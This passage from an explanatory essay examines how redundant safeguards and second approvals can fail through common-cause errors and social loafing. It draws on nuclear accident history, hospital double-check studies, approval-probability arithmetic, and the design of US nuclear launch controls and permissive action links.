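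This chain of events was not very likely. The radar was a small target, and the United States had other warning radars that would have shown no missiles. The loss of Thule would not have launched anything automatically. The 1961 blackout shows that the flights had a benefit, so the crash does not prove that they did more harm than good. But an unarmed aircraft could have watched the radar just as well, without bringing four hydrogen bombs to the place where an explosion was most likely to be mistaken for an attack.

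The flights also fit Sagan's point about interests. In 1966 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed ending the airborne alert because missiles had taken over much of the bombers' job. Strategic Air Command and the Joint Chiefs resisted, and the compromise kept four bombers in the air each day. The command assigned one of them to Thule without telling civilian officials because it decided they had no need to know. After the crash, American and Danish officials insisted that the bomber had come near Greenland only because of the emergency. According to the Nuclear Information Project's *Denmark's Thulegate* (2004), declassified documents later showed that it had been loitering above the base.

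The Air Force did learn something, however, and ended the airborne alert immediately. In 1974 a satellite link to Thule began doing part of the bomber's job, and by 1979 weapons scientists had developed an explosive that was much less likely to detonate in a crash.

### The problem of redundancy problem

After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that extra guards could make these sites less secure, for reasons that apply to most kinds of redundancy.

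Added safeguards may not be independent, so a single cause can disable several at once. The design researcher Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes a DC-10 airliner that lost all its hydraulic lines at once because they ran through the same damaged section of fuselage. When the safeguards are guards, the shared cause might be a traitor who lets the attackers in, and every new recruit adds to the chance of hiring one.

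People may also be less careful because others are checking. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Sagan explains in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* that nobody double-checked the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. The plane spent more than 24 hours on runways without the guards that nuclear weapons require, and its pilots would not have known to follow nuclear procedures in an emergency.

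Finally, people may respond to added safety by taking more risk, which Sagan calls overcompensation. A driver with better brakes can follow the car in front more closely, and a manager with a backup part may accept a fault in the main one.

Whether these effects outweigh the benefit of another guard depends on their size. To illustrate the effect of guards relaxing, Sagan assumed that a guard working alone is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody has data to support such numbers and that slightly different ones reverse the result. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming that the guards' successes and failures are otherwise independent.

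| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard does slight harm, and six guards are useless. Bunn finds this implausible because facilities around the world employ many more than six. If effectiveness instead falls by a fixed proportion with each added guard, extra guards at worst stop helping over this range.

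Bunn also points out that more guards can reduce the danger from a traitor. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a serious problem, but one among 20 probably isn't, and a larger force has enough people to apply the two-person rule. Navid Ghaffarzadegan later simulated Sagan's three effects in *How a System Backfires* (2008). Common-cause failures could make a growing guard force less effective overall, and shirking made this worse, but overcompensation did not make the system backfire. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so the size of the effects at real sites remains unknown. Bunn suggested measuring them in the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

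### Gradual decay

A safeguard can also stop working without anyone adding or removing anything. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of departures from a rule because none has yet ended in disaster.

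Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for. They investigated, decided that enough rubber remained and that the second ring would hold if the first failed, and approved further flights. Later flights caused more damage, but the shuttle came back each time, so the engineers treated the damage as something they understood and came to accept more of it.

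The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer warned that the O-rings might not seal in the unusual cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers withdrew the objection. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Following the rules more strictly would not have helped much, because they had approved each step through the official process.

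Leveson, Dulac and colleagues note in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that confidence in the backup O-ring contributed to the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and that the failure of the first ring then caused the backup to fail. NASA had formally recognized in 1982 that the backup might not work, and it then waived its own requirement for one. Such waivers were common. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle program had more than 3,000 of them at any time, for a little over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy the vehicle.

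At NASA, managers knew about the departures and approved them. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, described a less visible process in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. An American radar plane was monitoring the area.

Snook's explanation was practical drift, in which each group slowly adapts written procedures to suit its own daily work. The rules called for fighters to sweep the area before other aircraft entered, but the helicopters routinely went in first. Helicopter crews also used a different radio frequency from the fighters. Each habit made sense locally and caused no trouble while the groups worked apart. When they suddenly met, each expected the others to be following the original rules. The fighter pilots were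 supposed to check each other, but as John Carroll (2004) notes in *Redundancy As A Design Principle and An Operating Principle*, each assumed the other had identified the helicopters.

### Can either theory be wrong?

Todd La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said the Berkeley group had asked how certain organizations perform so well, and had never claimed that good management could rule out accidents. Perrow had asked why some systems eventually fail whatever their managers do. On this view, both could be right about the same organization. La Porte was right that the questions differ, but his reply also made the high-reliability work much less useful to anyone deciding whether a dangerous system is safe enough to run.

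Sagan's evidence did not settle the matter either, because both sides can explain a near miss. When one switch prevents a nuclear explosion, a follower of Perrow can point to the three devices that failed, and an admirer of the system to the fourth that worked. Sagan's own verdict, in a passage that Milan quotes in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, was that the military was less successful than people knew but more successful than they should reasonably have expected.

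Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it predicts that accidents are inevitable but not how often they will occur. A system that has run for 50 years without one may still have one later. Disasters do not clearly confirm the theory either. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez bore out Perrow's theory perfectly, but Perrow says that none of them was a true system accident, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he excludes Fukushima as well. These exclusions are consistent, but they leave few major disasters that clearly support the theory.

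Perrow's chart is easier to test, and Leveson and colleagues think it fails. It puts airliners and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous cell, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Oil refineries and mines, which Perrow rated as less prone to system accidents or grouped with safer industries, have often had poor safety records. Perrow could answer that he was predicting only one kind of accident. But he admitted in a footnote that he might have classed some industries as loosely coupled partly because they had few accidents, which would make the argument circular. To test the chart properly, researchers would have to classify particular designs before looking at their accident records.

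High-reliability theory has a similar problem, since an organization that has a disaster can lose the "high-reliability" label. Leveson and colleagues also deny that the Berkeley cases contradict Perrow. They argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. If so, the Berkeley group mostly studied systems that Perrow's theory also predicts would be safe.

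Their broader criticism is that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm. The operators at Three Mile Island reliably followed their training, and this damaged the reactor. Conversely, a nuclear missile that cannot launch is very unreliable, but it will not start a war by accident. Making every person and part more reliable will not prevent accidents that arise from how they interact.

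This also weakens Perrow's pessimism. He argued that safety measures add complexity and so cause new accidents, but Leveson and colleagues reply that this is mainly true of redundancy. Engineers can instead remove the hazard, for example by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires. Such changes often make a system simpler, but they are not always possible, since nobody can replace the explosive in a nuclear deterrent with something harmless.

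The Fermi case is enough to prove that a safeguard can cause the accident it is meant to prevent. But the dispute did not establish that safeguards usually do more harm than good, and the airlines' record is strong evidence that they need not. How much a backup helps depends mostly on how likely it is to fail at the same time as whatever it backs up.

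## How much a second approval or a backup adds

Suppose a company has someone approve every large payment. Each approver passes 1% of bad payments and fails to approve 5% of good ones, either by blocking them mistakenly or by being unavailable. These invented numbers illustrate how different approval rules affect wrongful action and failure to act.

With one approver, the company sends out a bad payment with probability 0.01 and holds up a good one with probability 0.05. If two people must both agree, a bad payment goes out only when both pass it, which happens with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so wrongful action becomes a hundred times rarer. But a good payment gets both approvals with probability only 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the company holds up almost one in ten (0.0975), nearly double the failure to act with one approver.

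### The arithmetic of k-of-n approval

Requiring two of two is one case of k-of-n approval, in which any k of n named people must agree. If each person independently approves a request with probability p, the probability that at least k of them approve it is

A(p) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. For a bad payment, p is 0.01 and A(p) is the rate of wrongful action. For a good payment, p is 0.95 and 1 − A(p) is the rate of failure to act.

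Under a two-of-three rule, for example, a bad payment goes out if at least two of the three people approve it. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 (exactly two approve) + 0.01³ (all three approve), or about 0.0003. A good payment fails if at least two people block or miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.007.

| Approvals required | Passes a bad payment | Blocks a good payment |
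|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1 of 2 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
| 2 of 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0975 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.0003 | 0.007 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.000001 | 0.143 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

The ordinary backup is a one-of-two rule, where either person's approval is enough, such as when a deputy can sign while the manager is away. Compared with a single approver, it makes failure to act 20 times rarer but doubles the rate of wrongful action.

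Requiring two of three approvers is better than relying on a single approver both for stopping bad payments and for letting good ones through. A bad payment needs two people to approve it, and the company can lose any one approver without holding up a good payment. Factories face a similar choice when several inspectors examine the same products without seeing each other's verdicts. Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025), in *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, modeled this and found that majority rule works well even when inspectors make quite a lot of mistakes, while requiring unanimity rejects too many good batches unless inspection errors are very rare.

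Whether unanimity is worth its cost depends on how common bad requests are and how much harm each error does. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) combines these in one formula, building on work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz:

expected loss = (share of good proposals missed) + κ × (share of bad proposals accepted).

Here κ is the number of bad proposals for each good one, multiplied by the harm of accepting a bad proposal relative to the harm of missing a good one. In the payment example, requiring two of two approvals instead of two of three lowers the share of bad payments accepted by about 0.0002 and raises the share of good payments missed by about 0.09. Unanimity is better only if κ is above roughly 456. If the company gets one bad request for every 1,000 good ones, sending a bad payment would have to be about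 456,000 times as harmful as holding up a good one. Losing a payment entirely costs only about 7,300 times as much as delaying it for a day at 5% annual interest, so two of three is clearly better. Unanimity might be better for an action that could kill a great many people.

The table leaves out some weaknesses of the two-of-three rule. The company has to find a third person competent to judge. A dishonest employee who needs two accomplices can look for them among three people instead of winning over a particular two. If staff can resubmit a blocked payment until it passes, each attempt gives the approvers another chance to make a mistake. The biggest weakness, which all the multi-person rules share, is that the arithmetic assumes the approvers make their mistakes independently.

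### When approvers make the same mistake

Nuclear engineers were among the first to quantify common-cause failures. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen trace the first guidance on modeling them to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which American regulators published in 1975.

The simplest tool is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a cause that hits every component at once, and that the rest are independent. As PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains, each failure event in the model therefore involves either a single component or the whole group.

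The model works for approvers too. If each one wrongly passes a bad payment with probability p, and all n must agree, the chance that the payment goes out is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Suppose β is 0.1. Of each approver's 0.01 chance of error, 0.001 is shared with the other approvers and 0.009 is independent. Two approvers both pass a bad payment with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. That is about a ninth of the rate for one approver, but eleven times the 0.0001 expected if all their errors were independent. A third approver lowers the rate only to about 0.0010, and adding more can't bring it below 0.001, because every approver makes the shared mistakes.

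Once a company has two approvers, it usually gains more by making them less alike than by adding a third. Halving β to 0.05 would cut the rate of wrongful action to about 0.0006. Requiring a third approver would lower the rate much less and would hold up more good payments.

Requiring two of three approvers is still better than relying on one. If β is 0.1 for both kinds of error, the two-of-three rule passes about 0.12% of bad payments and blocks about 1.1% of good ones. But β may differ between the two. *State-dependent error correlations* lets the correlation between voters differ for good and bad proposals, which is realistic because approvers tend to be ill or traveling at different times, while a well-forged invoice may fool everyone who sees it.

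When two approvers make the same mistake, the cause is usually mundane. They may read the same confusing screen, as three people at Citibank did before approving a mistaken payment in 2020. They may use different screens that draw on the same wrong database. They may both report to the executive who wants the deal done, have learned the same incorrect rule in the same training course, or be rushing to finish before the bank closes. Adding another approver from the same office does not remove any of these causes.

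The model is crude, since a real cause might affect only two of three approvers. PTC's documentation describes an alternative, the alpha model, which gives separate probabilities for exactly two failures, exactly three, and so on. A bigger problem is that nobody seems to have measured β for executives approving payments or officers approving orders. A rough comparison comes from organizations that have two people type the same data and then compare the two versions, which catches every error except those both people make in the same way. Nakata's *Improving Human Reliability On Checking* cites a finding that 10–15% of typing errors survive this. That is close to the β of 0.1 used here, but typists do not usually discuss each entry or worry about contradicting a superior, so β for approvers could well be higher.

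### How well people check one another

Hospitals provide the best evidence, because many require a second nurse to check medicines before a patient gets them. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Johanna Westbrook (2026) describes how her team followed 298 nurses at an Australian children's hospital as they gave about 5,100 doses to more than 1,500 children. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for nearly 70% of the doses, meaning that two nurses were each supposed to check the drug, the dose and the calculation without hearing the other's answer.

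The nurses double-checked more than nine in ten of these doses, but only 1% of the doses got an independent check. Almost all the other checks were primed, meaning that one nurse told the other something about what she should find, such as the name of the drug. Errors were common because the researchers counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. They found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. After they adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), which shows no clear benefit but does not rule out a modest one. The researchers also could not tell whether independent checks work, because the nurses did only 36 of them where the policy required them.

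Double-checks did seem to help when they were voluntary. Nurses asked for one on about a quarter of the doses that did not require it, and these doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. The nurses who asked were more often inexperienced, so they may have sought help when they were unsure and paid attention to the answer. But because nurses chose which doses to have checked, those doses may have differed from the rest in other ways.

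A second check can fail even when both people examine the step that contains the mistake. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers observed staff treating simulated emergencies and identified 29 errors that were present at the double-check. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step and approved it.

Westbrook's team then ran a randomized trial of independent checking with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each nurse worked both alone and in a pair, in simulations with planted errors. Single nurses caught 66% of the errors and pairs caught 78%. The pairs missed 22%, but they should have missed only about 12% if the two nurses' misses were fully independent.

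One reason is social loafing, people's tendency to put less effort into a shared task. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when working alone than as the first of two checkers. In this group, pairs did no better than single nurses, finding 67% of errors against 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced nurses found 63% of errors alone and 83% in pairs, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were independent. Westbrook's article reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors in pairs, but this must refer to each nurse's own performance, since the pairs caught more between them.

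Psychologists have found the same problem among people who monitor machines. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people are less likely than one to trust faulty automation. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, 144 students flew a simple computer simulation as 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. An automated aid told them when to respond to gauges and map positions. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

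On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number. If one person alone misses about 31% of the events, two equally attentive and independent monitors should together miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. The co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems, to imitate a real co-pilot's other duties, so they probably watched the screen less closely than the pilots. The students were not trained pilots, so the result may not apply to professional crews.

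Crews who learned about the specific errors people make with automation followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions (2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training), but they were no better at noticing events the aid had missed. Telling crews that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify".

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested whether accountability would help when people checked an automated system with a partner. Participants who expected the experimenters to judge only the team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with both partners' findings combined, these teams did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people did alone, and the team found more failures.

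Systematic reviews have generally found little evidence that a second check reduces errors. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found only nine studies relevant to high-risk industries outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, proofreading and visual search. None of the nine showed two people detecting errors better than one. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found too little evidence to say whether double-checks reduce errors or harm, and only three of the studies it reviewed reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

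Yet some experiments do find a benefit. In Douglass, Elder and colleagues' *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked identified a planted error, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single checks. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes experiments in which people searched images for rare targets. Combining the judgments of two people who had worked separately increased detection and reduced false alarms. When 18 people learned to spot tumors in mammograms, averaging two people's results helped whether 5% or 50% of the scans had tumors.

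The evidence suggests that a second check can help if the second person really checks, but that it usually adds much less than multiplying the error rates would imply. A signature from someone who has just heard the right answer may add almost nothing.

### Making the second check more independent

The easiest way to improve a second check is to hide the result of the first. In railway workshops, for example, a second inspector checking whether a bolt is tight may see the first inspector's chalk mark. Masuda, Nakamura and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of independent double check on prevention of human error*, imitated this by asking students to find and mark certain Japanese characters on a crowded screen. Either the same student or a different one then checked screens again, with the first set of marks visible on some and hidden on others.

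Every kind of double-check left fewer missed characters than a single check. When the same student checked twice, hiding the marks from the first check significantly reduced the number missed, and one person checking this way did about as well as two people. Students who could see their own marks also finished the second check faster, presumably because they looked less carefully. So someone working alone may get much of the benefit of a colleague by starting again from a clean copy, at least in a simple visual search. Checking again won't help someone who has misunderstood what to look for.

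In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs to look for misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together.

It also helps to give the checkers different jobs. In laboratory experiments reported in *The Validity of Human Defense-in Depths* (Shimakura and Tanaka, 2003), two checks worked best when all the checks were of the same kind. According to Masuda and colleagues, when the task was checking addresses on envelopes, groups of three or more caught a smaller share of the errors than groups of two, much as Sagan feared with extra guards. In the second task, sorting bottles, each person checked something different, such as the label, size or number, and detection kept improving as more people joined. A later researcher criticized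 the study for not testing whether these differences were statistically significant. But the beta-factor model gives a reason to expect such a pattern, because people who use different methods are less likely to share a cause of error. For a payment, one approver could compare the amount with the contract while the other phones the recipient on a number that does not come from the payment request.

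The design of the form that checkers fill in can also matter. Nakata points out that most items on a checklist are fine, so people get used to answering "yes" and may do so without looking. He suggests asking for something the checker cannot guess, such as how bright a light is instead of whether it is on. An approver could likewise type in the amount and recipient from the original contract instead of clicking "approve" beneath figures someone else entered. Nakata gives practical examples but no measurements, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

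Organizations can test their checks by planting errors. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff gave a painkiller in a simulation with hidden mistakes and hazards. 55% noticed a documented allergy, and staff completed a median of one of the seven items in the required double-check. A record of signatures would probably not have revealed these lapses.

Planted errors can also show whether two checkers tend to miss the same things. Wolfe and colleagues (2024) explain the logic for visual searches in which someone sees the same display twice. If misses are random, the chance of missing a target both times should be the product of the two individual miss rates. If some targets are hard to see, double misses will be more common. Suppose a bank plants 200 bad payments and each of two approvers misses 20 of them. If their mistakes are independent, about two payments should get past both. If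 eight do, β is about 0.36, and the bank would probably do better to change what the approvers see than to add a third approver. The bank must also make sure that it can stop every planted payment before the money leaves, and that the approvers cannot tell planted payments from real ones.

In Westbrook's observational study, a second check took about six minutes, and nurses in the randomized trial overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses do not follow the rules. Westbrook wants hospitals to stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She points to an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors or deaths among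 4,417 children over 40 months. Leaving the decision to nurses is reasonable for mistakes they suspect they might make, but it offers no protection against someone who is confidently wrong, or who wants to do harm and would never ask for a second opinion. For rare irreversible actions, an organization can take much longer than six minutes over a check.

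## Dividing the ability to launch nuclear weapons

A second approver adds little if both people rely on the same screen or the same colleague. The designers of American nuclear forces reduced this problem by dividing what a launch requires among people in different places. A missile crew has launch keys but needs an unlock code from its superiors, who have no keys. One crew's keys are also not enough to launch.

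### From the command center to the missile

After the president chooses a strike and proves his identity, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon converts his order into an encrypted Emergency Action Message. According to Knight-Boyle, the message is only about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time and two kinds of code. Lewis and Tertrais explain that authentication codes prove the sender has the right to give the order, and enabling codes unlock the weapons. The center could send the message within a minute, and the crews would have it seconds later.

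Each missile crew consists of two officers in an underground launch control center. They open a locked safe, take out a card called a sealed authenticator, and compare its codes with those in the message. If the codes match, the officers enter the number of the strike plan, which redirects the missiles from the empty ocean where they point in peacetime. They then use the unlock code to enable the missiles. *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article by Wiese, quotes an officer who compares this step to cocking a pistol.

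The two officers must turn a key and three switches at the same time to launch. At Delta One, a Cold War launch center in South Dakota, the launch switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*.

The distance stops an officer who wants to launch alone, but not two officers who agree to launch. A group of outside scientists and officials worried about this when they reviewed the Minuteman missile in 1961, the year before the first missiles went on alert. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) doubted that people working in similar conditions act independently. It had no systematic data, but noted that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers tend to come in spurts. The committee wanted a simple barrier to keep the two officers from seeing each other during a launch. It also thought two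 people were too few for a system that could fire 50 missiles at once.

### How the crews vote

The Air Force groups its Minuteman missiles into squadrons of 50, each with five two-officer crews. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and the missiles fire once two crews have voted. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused.

That is true if the six make up three whole crews. But each crew needs both of its officers, so four refusals from four different crews would be enough to prevent a launch. An unauthorized launch would also take at least four officers, because two complete crews would have to cooperate, and they would need the unlock code. The low threshold mainly protects against failure to act, because if an attack destroyed three of the five centers, the other two could still fire every missile in the squadron.

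A crew that thinks another crew is launching wrongly can try to inhibit the launch. But Wiese reports that several other crews can override that attempt, so one crew alone cannot block an authorized order.

The U.S. Air Force committee found that in the original design, if one center sent a launch order and another inhibited it, the missiles stayed primed until someone had visited every silo to reset them. Until then, a single launch order from a different center would fire them. Stopping one wrongful launch therefore removed the need for a second vote on the next, just when the other crews would be tense. The committee recommended that the missiles reset themselves after a short delay. But it also insisted that no officer should be able to inhibit a launch permanently, because any one launch officer could then have blocked retaliation.

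The committee also found a way around the voting system. During maintenance, one person could reach the decoders in a silo and learn the launch codes. With enough time, that person could imitate two crews and launch every missile in the squadron. The committee wanted the decoders to erase their codes as soon as anyone opened the equipment, and two people to be present whenever anyone handled codes, from the factory to the silo. The Air Force now changes the codes every year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this requires opening the launch sites and can take up to 20 hours.

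It would have been safer to station separate officers beside each silo with a switch that cut power to the igniter. The Air Force's missile division estimated that this would double the cost of operating the missiles over five years. The division also argued that people would relax other precautions if they knew someone was standing by the switch, but the committee thought training could prevent this. The committee settled for a remote switch in the launch center, and acknowledged that its being in the same room as the launch officers was a weakness.

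The committee also distrusted the minute probabilities that engineers had calculated for an accidental launch, because the chance that they had overlooked the worst kind of failure was probably much higher. A crew manual from 1962 suggests the committee was right to worry. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, quotes the manual's warning about one alarm (Blair 2015). The alarm meant that about half the conditions for a launch were already present and one more error could start the countdown. The crew could hold the missile for about two hours and 40 minutes by recalibrating it. After that, Blair says, the only measure left was to park a truck on the silo's lid, in the hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. He says security teams did this several times during the Cold War after false signs of a launch.

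Aircraft provide a backup if the crews are dead or cut off. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that the crews must answer a prompt every six hours. If none of them does, the missiles begin to accept commands from an airborne launch center. Someone aboard the aircraft must still send a valid code before any missile launches.

The five centers are not fully independent of one another either. In October 2010 all five in one Wyoming squadron lost normal communication with their 50 missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one mechanical part had apparently failed, which put the centers' routine queries out of step and jammed the network. The crews needed about 45 minutes to find and isolate the fault.

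### Permissive action links

Keys and votes offer little protection if someone steals the weapon. Around 1960 this was a pressing concern in Europe, where the United States had placed nuclear weapons near the front line and on its allies' aircraft. A survey of the public record by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, hosted by Columbia University, includes an account of an American inspection team that found a German or Turkish aircraft on a runway, ready to take off with live nuclear weapons and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the aircraft started to leave without permission, but Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

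A permissive action link (PAL) was a better safeguard. In the prototype Agnew described in 1961, an electronic or electromechanical decoder deep inside the weapon interrupted the arming circuits until the right code arrived through a cable. A thief could reach the cable but would have to take the bomb apart to reach the decoder. President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962.

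Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that permissive action links (PALs) were meant to protect weapons that were in allied custody or might be captured by an enemy, and had nothing to do with rogue American launch officers. The military resisted PALs at first because a lock might jam or a code might fail to arrive. It came to accept them partly because they let it move weapons closer to the front without losing control of the weapons if Soviet troops overran the position.

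The United States was slow to install PALs. The American missiles in Turkey still had none during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. In 1974, when two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey) were fighting each other, the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller weapons still lacked PALs and that some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. The remaining weapons received PALs over the next two years, but in 1981 about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks.

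The Columbia University survey describes the successive types:

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Two people could each hold half of the longer combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | For missiles; the crew plugged in a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; an aircrew could enter the code from the cockpit |
| Category C | 6 digits | Too many wrong codes disabled the bomb |
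| Category D | 6 digits | Different codes could unlock groups of weapons, run an exercise or disable the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Apparently similar to D, with a longer code |

The limit on wrong codes matters as much as the length. Without a limit, a thief entering a four-digit code every ten seconds could try all 10,000 in about 28 hours. If a lock allowed only ten attempts at a six-digit code, the chance of guessing it would be one in 100,000.

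Designers also had to stop people from going around the lock. In the later types, an attempt to bypass the PAL makes the weapon unusable until the factory rebuilds it. According to a 1987 study, even a thief with full drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory would probably fail without the code. Outsiders cannot check this conclusion because the details are secret.

Permissive action links (PALs) give weapons on long-range missiles less protection against unauthorized use. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), technicians unlock the PALs on missile warheads before fitting the warheads to the missiles. After that, the code that protects against an unauthorized launch is the one that controls the missile.

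### The dispute over the eight zeros

Blair claimed in 2004 that this barrier had been a sham for years. He said the Air Force, more worried about launch delays than unauthorized launches, had set the Minuteman unlock code to eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. After news reports revived the story, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether it was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

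Blair responded by citing the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 technical manual shows a panel with eight code wheels, all at zero, and lists this as their normal setting. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch on this panel but none for entering a code. A new manual in 1978 included a step for entering the code.

According to its official history for 1977, which Blair also quotes, Strategic Air Command made the change because it wanted to let one officer in each crew sleep during a shift. This weakened the two-person rule. To compensate, the command removed the enabling code from the launch centers and installed panels that needed a code that would arrive from outside with the launch order.

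The manuals strongly support Blair, and the quoted denial does not explain them. The denial might be literally true if it means only that nobody ever used that code to enable a missile for a real launch order. More importantly, the official history confirms that the launch centers already held the enabling code before 1977, whatever its digits were, so enough crews acting together could have launched without the president. The 1961 committee had noticed this weakness when it accepted an enabling switch in the same room as the launch officers.

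Bellovin corrects Blair by noting that the zeros were on a control for the missile, not on a PAL inside the warhead. A thief who removed the warhead would still have had to get past any locks it contained.

The code from outside protects the missiles only until someone sends it. Blair and colleagues explain that an order for a limited strike can carry a selective code, which unlocks particular missiles for particular targets. But a president who feared losing contact might also release the universal code, which unlocks everything. Any two crews in a squadron could then launch the rest of its missiles without a further order. Replacing the codes would take about a day at a missile base, and submarines might need days or weeks to return to port for new ones. So the safeguard could be weakest after the first launch, when restraint might matter most.

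### Submarines

On an American missile submarine, the captain and the executive officer receive the order and open a safe for the key that fires the missiles. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch needs four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order arrived. Many other crew members have jobs to do before a launch, so a launch would be hard to hide from the rest of the crew.

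For decades the Navy relied on these procedures and had no lock that needed a code from outside the submarine. It needed one less than the Army or the Air Force did, because foreign troops were unlikely to capture a submarine at sea and no ally had custody of its weapons. A lock could also do more harm on a submarine, which is hard to reach by radio when submerged. A crew that received no code could not retaliate, even if it knew that an attack had destroyed Washington.

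Submarines were the last part of the nuclear force to get a coded control device, which the Navy finished installing in 1997. The device controls the launch, so it resembles the Minuteman panels more than a permissive action link inside a warhead. Because of it, the officers aboard can no longer launch missiles by agreeing among themselves.

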